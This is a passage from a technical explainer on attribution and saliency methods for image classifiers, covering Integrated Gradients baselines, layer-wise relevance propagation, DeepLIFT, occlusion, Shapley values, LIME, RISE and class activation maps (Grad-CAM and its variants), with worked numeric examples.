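| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |

The method satisfies completeness, meaning that with the exact integral, the attributions always add up to the change in score. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 were usually enough to come within 5%. Users can check the approximation by adding up the attributions. If the total doesn't match the change in score, they need more steps.

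### How the baseline changes the map

The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit, however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, black pixels get none, so the black ball is again missing from the map.

In a small invented example, a classifier's score is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the ball, where black is 0 and white is 1. A black ball on a white background therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1.

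| Baseline | Credit to the background | Credit to the ball |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 1 | 0 |
| All mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All white | 0 | 1 |

All three maps are complete, because each row adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions describe the image alone. Here all three baselines score exactly zero, so this advice gives no reason to choose one over another. The maps still have different meanings, since the first compares the image with a black one and the last compares it with a white one.

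They also ask that a baseline contain no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, and artefacts of the alteration would then show up in the map. They recommend a black image for object recognition, and note that random noise also contains no objects but may produce a map that shows edges less cleanly.

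The choice of baseline can affect the conclusions drawn from attributions. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges. They took this to mean that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. But they used a black baseline, so the signs strictly show the effect of brightening each pixel from black to its actual colour. A baseline of healthy tissue might have given a different pattern.

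Sarpong and Commey list the alternatives that later researchers have used. One averages the results over many baselines from the training images, so the image is compared with a typical picture instead of a black one. Others change the path, for instance by gradually sharpening a blurred copy of the image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides up the score itself. It follows four steps:

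1. Run the network on the image and store every neuron's activation.
2. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to the class score.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, meaning its activation times the connecting weight.
4. Add up the shares that each lower neuron receives, and repeat the division until the relevance reaches the pixels.

If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ its weight into neuron j, the relevance of neuron i is:

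Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1. The first input receives ¾ of 8, which is 6, and the second receives 2. No relevance is lost, so every layer has the same total relevance and the pixels' scores add up to the class score. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where as much current flows out of each junction as flows in.

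Conservation alone doesn't determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues point out that someone could divide it according to the absolute size of each contribution. The totals would still match, but every input's relevance would have the same sign as the prediction, so nothing in the image could count against it.

Mixed signs also cause trouble for the basic rule. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, they add up to 0.1, and a relevance of 8 becomes 240 for one input and −232 for the other. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator, at the cost of losing some relevance. The αβ-rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

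Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ, the plus and minus signs pick out its positive and negative parts, and α − β = 1 keeps the total constant. The choice of rule matters even in a mild case, with contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 8:

| Rule | First input (3) | Second input (−1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 8 | −2.67 | 5.33 |
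| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 16 | −8 | 8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The version with α = 1 and β = 0 has the best theoretical support. Montavon and colleagues derive it by approximating each ReLU separately with a linear function, provided no bias is positive. Its maps also change gradually as the image changes, whereas those from gradient times input can jump, but they never show evidence against a class. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one network while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one, and they suggest trying a wider set of rules if neither gives satisfactory maps. Users also mix rules within one network, so saying only that LRP was used does not fully describe the method. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, applied the ε-rule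 to the final layers and the αβ-rule to the convolutional ones.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, combines a baseline with a single backward pass. It runs the network on both the image and a reference input, and records how much every neuron's activation differs between the two. If Δt is the difference in the output and C(Δxᵢ, Δt) is the contribution of input i, the contributions must satisfy:

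Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

This is the same property as completeness. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with a multiplier, m = C(Δx, Δt)/Δx. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU or any other unit with one input, the "Rescale" rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer in the same way as gradients.

A network can compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from its reference value of 0 to 2, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier for the whole network is also ½. The attribution to x is therefore ½ × 2 = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

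Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP also avoids the saturation problem, but LRP's basic rule fails on this example. The ReLU outputs zero at x = 2, so the rule assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to the ReLU.

DeepLIFT needs much less computation than Integrated Gradients because it does not take steps along a path. DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule share a weakness: they can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input but calculate it differently.

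The two research groups also disagreed about a harder case, how to assign credit for the minimum of two inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule both give all the credit to x₁. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs are relevant, and they added a rule, RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues mention that a method from game theory would give each input half the credit, and call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective". The answer depends on whether credit should reflect the effect of raising x₂ further, which would not change the output, or of setting it to zero, which would make the output zero.

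### When the rules give the same map

The basic LRP rule matches gradient times input in simple networks without biases, and Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the match can hold with biases too. On the route from pixel i through neuron j to the output neuron k, the output passes a share aⱼwⱼₖ/aₖ of its relevance to j, and j passes a share aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ of that to the pixel. The output's relevance is its activation aₖ, so multiplying it by the two shares cancels aⱼ and aₖ. This leaves aᵢ × wᵢⱼwⱼₖ, the pixel's value times the product of the weights along the route. Adding up all the routes through active neurons gives the pixel's value times its gradient.

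The proof needs four conditions:

- The network uses ReLUs or similar piecewise linear units.
- The denominators include the biases.
- The stabilising term ε is zero or vanishingly small.
- The relevance starts from the class score and not from the probability.

The αβ-rule does not reduce in this way because it divides positive and negative contributions separately.

If the network also has no biases, more methods produce the same map. Montavon and colleagues note that multiplying the image by any positive number then multiplies the score by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from the zero image to the photograph, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives gradient times input. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a zero reference does too, because every reference activation is zero and the multiplier for each ReLU is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is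 off. In such a network, agreement between the four methods would be no evidence that their shared map is right.

This result doesn't apply to the saturation example because min(x, 1) needs a bias to supply the constant 1. Most practical networks also have biases, so the methods can give different maps for them.

### The backward pass as a game

Research from 2025 and 2026 has changed explanations of how these rules relate to each other more than it has changed the rules themselves. *Playing the Network Backward* builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game on its connections. In the new version, play starts at the output and moves back towards the pixels. At each neuron, the current player chooses to stop or continue. If play continues, the size of each weight determines the chance of moving to the corresponding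 neuron in the layer below, and the turn passes to the opponent if the weight is negative.

When both players make their best choices, they continue through active ReLUs and stop at inactive ones. Routes with an even number of negative weights reach the pixel on the first player's turn, and those with an odd number reach it on the opponent's. The gradient equals the weighted total of the even routes minus that of the odd routes. If the players also choose the route, a "temperature" controls how strongly they favour the best one, and setting it to 1 gives the αβ-rule. Ancona and colleagues had earlier described several methods as modified gradients but had left this rule out.

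Users can also adjust the temperature, and lowering it concentrates the map on the strongest routes. On a vision transformer, a version tuned for localisation scored 0.711 for how much of the map fell on the labelled object, against 0.644 for the best existing methods. It was less faithful by the deletion test, however, scoring 7.48 against 6.43 for an LRP variant designed for transformers, where lower is better. A version tuned for the deletion test still scored 6.78. The version tuned for localisation was also more than four times as sensitive to small changes in the image as the standard αβ-rule.

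Researchers can also use the game to compare the routes behind two maps instead of the maps themselves. Across images, the similarity of the routes was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of the maps, so two nearly identical heatmaps can come from quite different calculations. The exact results cover only ReLU networks, and an extension to transformers treats their attention weights as fixed. A network's design does not determine which game to play, so the framework shows the assumptions behind each rule but not which rule is correct.

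## Hiding parts of the image and watching the output

Someone who can't see inside a classifier can still hide part of an image and check whether the classifier's score changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods based on this idea. The methods differ in how they hide features, which output they measure and how they turn the results into one number per feature.

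### A sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier was recognising the object in a photograph or its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, occlusion, scores each patch by how much the output falls when the square covers it:

Occlusionᵢ = S(x) − S(x with patch i hidden)

Covering the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded to the car's lettering, but Zeiler and Fergus found that the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an image can therefore produce a strong response inside the network without having much influence on the label.

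### When two patches hold the same evidence

Occlusion assigns little importance to evidence that appears twice in an image. Suppose a classifier can recognise a husky from either ear. Its score is 0.9 with both ears visible, 0.8 with either one hidden and 0 with both hidden. Hiding one ear lowers the score by 0.1, so occlusion assigns each ear an importance of 0.1. These values add up to 0.2, although hiding both ears would lower the score by 0.9.

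The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, also counts what a patch adds when other patches are hidden. If v(S) is the score with only the patches in the set S visible, and there are n patches, the credit for patch i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out patch i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the patches in S come before i in a random order. The formula therefore amounts to uncovering the patches one by one, crediting each with the change it brings, and averaging over all possible orders:

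| Order of uncovering | Credit to left ear | Credit to right ear |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right, then left | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion's value of 0.1 shows whether the classifier would cope with one covered ear. The Shapley value divides the whole score among the patches, so its credits add up to 0.9 and satisfy completeness. But 0.45 is an average, and hiding or uncovering one ear never changes the score by that amount.

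### Estimating Shapley values

The exact formula needs the score for every combination of visible patches, so n patches require 2ⁿ model calls. A 7 by 7 grid has about 563 trillion combinations. The usual approximation averages the score changes over only K random orders.

*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) proves that this average is correct in expectation and bounds its likely error. For n credits averaged over K orders, the chance that any credit is wrong by ε or more is at most 2n × exp(−2Kε²/R²), where R is the width of the range of possible changes. With 49 patches and a probability as the output, changes can range from −1 to 1, so R is 2. Guaranteeing errors below 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 6,100 orders, or roughly 290,000 model calls. This is a worst case, and far fewer calls are enough when most patches barely affect the score.

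Choosing the orders carefully also helps. *Shapley Values* (2025) examines pairing each random order with its reverse, and proves that this is exact when features interact at most two at a time. The husky's ears meet this condition, and the two orders in the table form such a pair. *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes another approach, which fits a simpler model to the sampled scores and extracts the Shapley values from it.

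### LIME

LIME also fits a simpler model, though not originally to obtain Shapley values. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate a classifier only in the neighbourhood of one input. For an image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels.
2. Make N copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out, and record the class probability for each copy.
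3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Select up to K superpixels and fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which of them are visible.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error:

L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the altered copy z. The linear model g, whose coefficients are the explanation, predicts that output from z′, a list of ones and zeros marking which superpixels are visible. D is the distance between the copy and the original image x, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

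The choice of σ can change the result considerably. If the linear model has a constant term and weights all four versions of the husky equally, each ear gets 0.45. As the weights concentrate on the versions closest to the original, each ear's credit falls towards the 0.1 that occlusion gives it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if the copies are weighted differently. Its method, Kernel SHAP, gives a copy with s of its n patches visible the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s patches. These weights are high when nearly everything is visible, as in LIME, but equally high when nearly everything is hidden.

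Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that LIME can't express some reasons for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no combination of visible superpixels will reveal why. A linear model may also fit badly even close to the image, though users can measure the error on the sampled copies. Because the copies are random, repeated runs can give different maps, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty.

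### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) doesn't need superpixels or a fitted model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average class score over random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks Mₖ, the estimate for pixel λ is:

RISE(λ) ≈ [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(λ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by the mask's value there, and E[M] is the average mask value. To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switched each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarged the grid smoothly until it was slightly larger than the image, and cropped it at a random position. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, and the random crop varies the grid's position.

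When a ResNet50 network found a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

Only the differences within a RISE map show which patches mattered, because the values themselves are not contributions. In the husky example, an ear gets 0.85, the average of 0.8 and 0.9, but a background patch with no effect still gets 0.625, the average score over all four combinations of visible and hidden ears. Software that rescales each map for display can make small differences look large.

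### Optimised masks

Instead of averaging over random masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the one that best isolates the evidence. A mask m has a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) at each location. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest hidden region that removes the class score:

m* = argmin [λ × Σ(1 − m) + S(x with mask m)]

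The parameter λ controls how heavily the method penalizes hiding more of the image. The goal of the reverse "preservation game" is to find the smallest visible region that keeps the score high.

In the husky example, if each patch is either hidden or visible and λ = 0.2, the deletion game hides both ears, because hiding only one would leave the score at 0.8. The preservation game keeps just one ear, because the second would add only 0.1 to the score but 0.2 to the penalty. Either ear would do equally well, so a patch missing from a preservation mask may still hold good evidence.

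Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by following gradients for 300 steps, so their method needs access to the network's gradients even though it explains the effect of edits to the image. Searching for the most damaging edit can also produce artefacts. In one case, the mask added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky instead of hiding the pole that the network had recognised. To discourage this, they optimise a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift it slightly at random between steps.

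### Patch size and number of samples

In occlusion, the size of the square determines which parts of the image are tested together. A small square may leave enough of an ear visible for the classifier to recognise it, while a large one may cover both the ear and the eye, so the method can't separate their effects. LIME has a similar limitation because it gives each superpixel a single number, however much the superpixel contains.

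With random masks, finer detail also requires more samples. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) found that RISE maps settled quickly on grids coarser than about 6 by 6 but were imprecise. Grids finer than 12 by 12 produced noisy maps unless there were more than 10,000 masks. When only a small share of a fine grid is visible, a mask rarely shows a whole feature, so the classifier may never receive the combination of parts it needs.

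Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Some of their maps still had background noise, especially for images with objects of different sizes. Faint spots on a RISE map may therefore disappear with more masks or a different random seed.

### What replaces the hidden pixels

All these methods measure the effect of replacing pixels, since a convolutional network can't accept an image with missing pixels. A fill colour has the same weakness as a baseline, so a black square can't hide a black ball. More seriously, partly covered photographs are unlike the classifier's training images, so its output may change because of the covering rather than because of what it hides.

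Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. With half the image hidden at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble a pattern of black squares. The predicted labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were hidden first.

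They then made LIME maps using eight different colours to fill the hidden patches. For ResNet-50, the most important patches in maps made with different colours agreed barely more than those in random maps.

**Blurring.** Fong and Vedaldi prefer blur because flat colours and noise more easily create sharp artificial edges. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how far classifiers' stated probabilities departed from their actual accuracy on masked images. Masking with blur instead of zero-valued pixels reduced the worst error from 0.262 to 0.037 for a vision transformer and from 0.377 to 0.071 for DenseNet121, but only from 0.418 to 0.416 for ResNet50. Blur is easy to compute, but it may not hide enough. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred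 region from what remains in it and around it.

**Inpainting and sampling.** A generative model can fill the hidden region with plausible content, but this requires running a second model, which may add its own artefacts. Another option is to average the classifier's score over many replacements, which multiplies the number of model calls. Covert and colleagues argue for sampling replacements that fit the visible pixels, because only this choice is consistent with the rules of probability.

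Realistic replacements can still give credit to something the classifier ignores. Suppose that a classifier scores 1 for "boat" whenever it finds water and 0 otherwise, and that half of its training photographs show a boat on water while the rest show neither. If only the boat is visible, a realistic sampler always paints water around it:

| Replacement for hidden parts | Neither visible | Boat visible | Water visible | Both visible | Shapley value of boat | Shapley value of water |
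|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the visible part | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the visible part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second row correctly shows that the classifier uses only the water, but computing it requires pictures of boats on dry land. Realistic pictures do not guarantee a faithful attribution. The first row uses only realistic pictures, but it gives half the credit to the boat because a boat is a reliable sign of water.

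**Changing the classifier.** Jain and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches missing reduced the problem. This requires another training run, and the resulting maps explain the new network instead of the original one. With a vision transformer, it is simpler to delete the hidden patches' tokens. This needs no fill colour, and in their tests the predicted label usually stayed the same or changed to a related one. But the user must be able to change how the network processes its input, so access to inputs and outputs is not enough.

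**Correcting the outputs.** Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier labelled "healthy" after they masked irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. They added a linear correction to the class scores, fitted to make predictions for masked images match those for the complete images. Across their medical datasets, this often reduced the bias from masking more than retraining or changing the network did, though retraining worked best on the brain scans.

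The correction may also remove effects that the explanation is supposed to measure. If a mask covers the tumour, the prediction ought to change, yet the fitting procedure still favours the original answer. Decker and colleagues use a more cautious correction that adjusts the classifier's confidence according to how much of the image is hidden, without changing the class ranking. This correction made LIME and Kernel SHAP maps more stable when the image changed slightly, although a stable map can still be wrong.

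### The number of model calls

A plain gradient needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The alternatives in this section usually need hundreds or thousands of passes. The table uses published settings where they exist, and a 7 by 7 grid for the Shapley values:

| Method | Setting | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 64 by 64 pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 image | 442 forward |
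| Optimised mask | 300 steps | 300 forward, 300 backward |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 copies | 1,000 to 5,000 forward |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 masks | 4,000 to 8,000 forward |
| Sampled Shapley values | 100 orders | About 4,800 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | All combinations | About 563 trillion forward |

Computers can process many masked copies at once, so the waiting time need not grow in proportion to their number. But when a company charges for each prediction, a RISE map costs thousands of times as much as the label it explains.

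Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, reduce the computation by dividing the image into quarters. Four quarters have 16 combinations, so their exact Shapley values take 16 model calls. The method then subdivides only the relevant quarters, and reaches a single relevant pixel in a 256 by 256 image in at most 128 calls. The results match the exact Shapley values for the whole image under conditions that suit tasks such as finding an infected cell in a blood sample, where one cell is enough to decide the label. The method doesn't suit a classifier that needs to see an ear and a tail together, because it hides the rest of the image while it examines each quarter.

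## Class activation maps

Positions in the last feature maps of a convolutional network correspond roughly to places in the image, but there are hundreds of these maps, and many have little to do with a given class. Class activation mapping multiplies each map by a weight for the chosen class and adds the results. The sum is a small grid of numbers, which software enlarges and lays over the image.

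### Splitting the class score by position

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that some networks already contain the right weights. These networks, which include ResNets, end with an averaging step (global average pooling) and one linear layer. Let Aₖ(p) be the value of feature map k in cell p, Z the number of cells, wₖ the weight of map k for the class, and b a constant, the bias. The class score is:

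S = Σₖ wₖ × [(1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p)] + b

Averaging first and weighting afterwards gives the same total as weighting first and averaging afterwards, so the score is also:

S = (1/Z) Σₚ M(p) + b, with M(p) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p)

The grid M is the class activation map (CAM), and its average is the class score apart from the bias. Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 1 and −0.5 and no bias:

| Cell | First map | Second map | Class activation map |
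|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network computes the score as 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is also the average of the last column. The top left cell added 1 to the score and the bottom right cell subtracted 0.5. With a bias of 0.3, the score would be 0.8, and no cell would account for the extra 0.3. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and say that this had almost no effect on accuracy.

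Each class has its own weights, so the map changes with the class. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

Many older networks did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of three of them, add a pooling layer and retrain them. The share of images given the wrong top label rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet recovered most of its lost accuracy.

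### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids this rebuilding. If several layers separate the feature maps from the class score, no single weight connects a map to a class, so Grad-CAM uses the average gradient instead:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p))

In the architecture that Zhou and colleagues used, raising one cell of map k by 1 raises the map's average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z in every cell, and so is its average, αₖ. This makes the Grad-CAM map, before the ReLU, equal to the class activation map divided by Z. In the 2 by 2 example, the weights become 0.25 and −0.125, and the grid holds 1 and −0.5 instead of 4 and −2. Software rescales the map for display, which removes the difference.

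The ReLU then turns the −0.5 into zero, so a viewer can no longer tell the bottom right cell, which counted against the class, from the two cells that had no effect. The remaining values add up to 1, but the score is 0.5.

*Grad-CAM* justifies the ReLU on the grounds that negative cells probably belong to other objects. Without it, the error in locating the labelled object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but someone who wants to know why a score was so low needs the negative cells it discards. Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers them. In the example, only the bottom right cell would then light up.

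Averaging the gradients can also lose information when more layers follow the feature maps. Suppose a score equals the top left value of a 2×2 feature map minus its bottom right value, and these values are 4 and 1. The score is 3, but the gradients are 1, −1, 0 and 0. They average to zero, so Grad-CAM returns a blank map. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gets 4 and −1, which add up to the score of 3.

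The two methods agree when the gradient is the same in every cell. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) reports practically identical scores for them on ImageNet photographs. On face-recognition networks, which do not pool their feature maps, Grad-CAM's maps looked spatially inconsistent.

### Changing the weights

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on maps of this kind. Most of the methods keep the weighted sum and change one part of the recipe:

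| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Adds up only the positive gradients, each with its own coefficient |
| Score-CAM | Weights a feature map by the score of an image masked with it |
| Ablation-CAM | Weights a feature map by how far the score falls without it |
| LayerCAM | Uses the positive gradient in each cell instead of one weight per map |
| Finer-CAM | Explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes |

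Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted maps that cover every object of a class when a photograph contains several. They imagined three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to the object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller patterns fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ gives each positive gradient a coefficient that is meant to even this out. With gₖ(p) as the gradient of the score, the formula simplifies to:

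wₖ = Σₚ cₖ(p) × ReLU(gₖ(p)), with cₖ(p) = 1 / [2 + gₖ(p) × Σ Aₖ]

In the imagined case the weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, much closer together. Lerma and Lucas (2022) found in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that the correction almost disappears in real networks. The coefficients for a sample image on the VGG16 network ranged only from about 0.48 to 0.53, and 10,000 further images also gave values close to ½. This is probably because the product in the denominator is small. In a network with average pooling, this product equals the feature map's contribution to the class score, and that score is split among hundreds of maps.

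A constant coefficient has no effect once software rescales the heatmap, so Grad-CAM++ with a constant coefficient is equivalent to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Lerma and Lucas found that Grad-CAM++ usually did no better than this simpler version. They also object that the coefficients occasionally become enormous, but if the feature maps have no negative values, this can happen only where the gradient is negative, and the ReLU removes those cells.

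Dropping negative gradients changes the map more than the final ReLU does. If both feature maps in the 2 by 2 example had their 4 in the top left cell, the class activation map would have 4 − 2 = 2 there, while a map made from only positive gradients would have 4. Grad-CAM++ may therefore cover more of an object partly because it leaves out evidence against the class.

### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, objected to using gradients at all. In one of their examples, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight marked an animal's head, but showing the network only that region raised the class score less than showing it the regions of two lower-weighted maps. Score-CAM gets its weights from this kind of trial:

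1. Enlarge a feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by it, so that only the region where the map was strong stays visible.
3. Run the network on the result and subtract the score of a baseline image.
4. Repeat for every feature map, convert the differences into positive weights that add up to 1, and add up the weighted maps.

The mask shows where a feature map responded, but not what it responded to. If both maps in the 2 by 2 example had their 4 in the same cell, they would produce the same mask and get the same weight, even though the classifier counts one for the class and the other against it. Ablation-CAM avoids this problem by setting the feature map to zero inside the network. Score-CAM's weights are also always positive, so with the usual non-negative feature maps it cannot show evidence against a class.

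Score-CAM needs one forward pass per feature map, or 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reduces the number of passes by grouping similar feature maps. The network may also react to the masking itself when it processes masked images.

In a test on 2,000 photographs, Wang and colleagues kept the half of each image that a method ranked highest. The class probability fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM and by 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test probably favours Score-CAM, because it closely resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights. The measure, Average Drop, is also flawed in its usual form, because it gives a perfect score to a map that highlights everything. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on artificial images with known evidence, and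 Average Drop agreed least with the true answer.

### Enlarging a coarse grid

None of these changes to the weights makes the grid finer. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last layer often has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software interpolates between these 49 values to fill in 50,176 pixels. This interpolation produces the smooth outline of the coloured blob, which therefore does not show the outline of the evidence.

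Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the result of guided backpropagation. This makes a cat's stripes visible, but the fine lines still come from guided backpropagation, which is poor at separating objects.

Earlier layers have finer grids, often 56 by 56, but they respond to edges and textures that many classes share. In *Grad-CAM*, maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at earlier layers of two networks. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers, but more where the grid size changed. A heatmap from this family therefore describes only one layer, so readers need to know which layer was used.

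Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which makes a map at an early layer and at each selected deeper layer, enlarges the maps to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a combined value of about 0.65, while one with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.009. The early layer supplies the detail, and the deeper layers remove what is irrelevant to the class. RefineCAM can't restore a region that one of the layers missed.

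The researchers scored the maps with ARCC, a measure that combines a removal test, a consistency check and a reward for highlighting less of the image. RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s score on two convolutional networks, from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but lowered it on a transformer. RefineCAM also lowered Guided Grad-CAM's score on all four networks tested.

These comparisons use maps from the earliest of the layers, where Grad-CAM++ is known to be noisy. They show that RefineCAM cleans up such maps, but not that it beats the usual map from the last layer. Multiplying numbers below 1 also tends to shrink the highlighted area, and a smaller area directly improves the ARCC score.

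### Cells that depend on distant pixels

A 7 by 7 map is hard to read because each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is usually much larger than the patch beneath it. With 3 by 3 filters, a cell draws on a 3 by 3 area after one layer and a 5 by 5 area after two, and the area grows faster each time the network shrinks its grid. In a deep network, the receptive field can exceed the whole image. The class score breaks down exactly into contributions from the cells of the feature map, but drawing a cell over its own patch of the photograph assumes that its contribution comes from that patch, which the derivation doesn't support.

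Zhang and Günther tested this assumption by altering the image in 500 small steps to push one cell's activations at a time towards zero. The pixels that changed showed what the cell had depended on. When ResNet101 processed a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small part, such as the head or an ear, and others on large areas of the body and background. In a shallower face-recognition network, the cells they examined stayed roughly aligned with the pixels beneath them. In two deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. A bright cell at the top of such a map could make a viewer think the network had used the forehead when it had used the nose.

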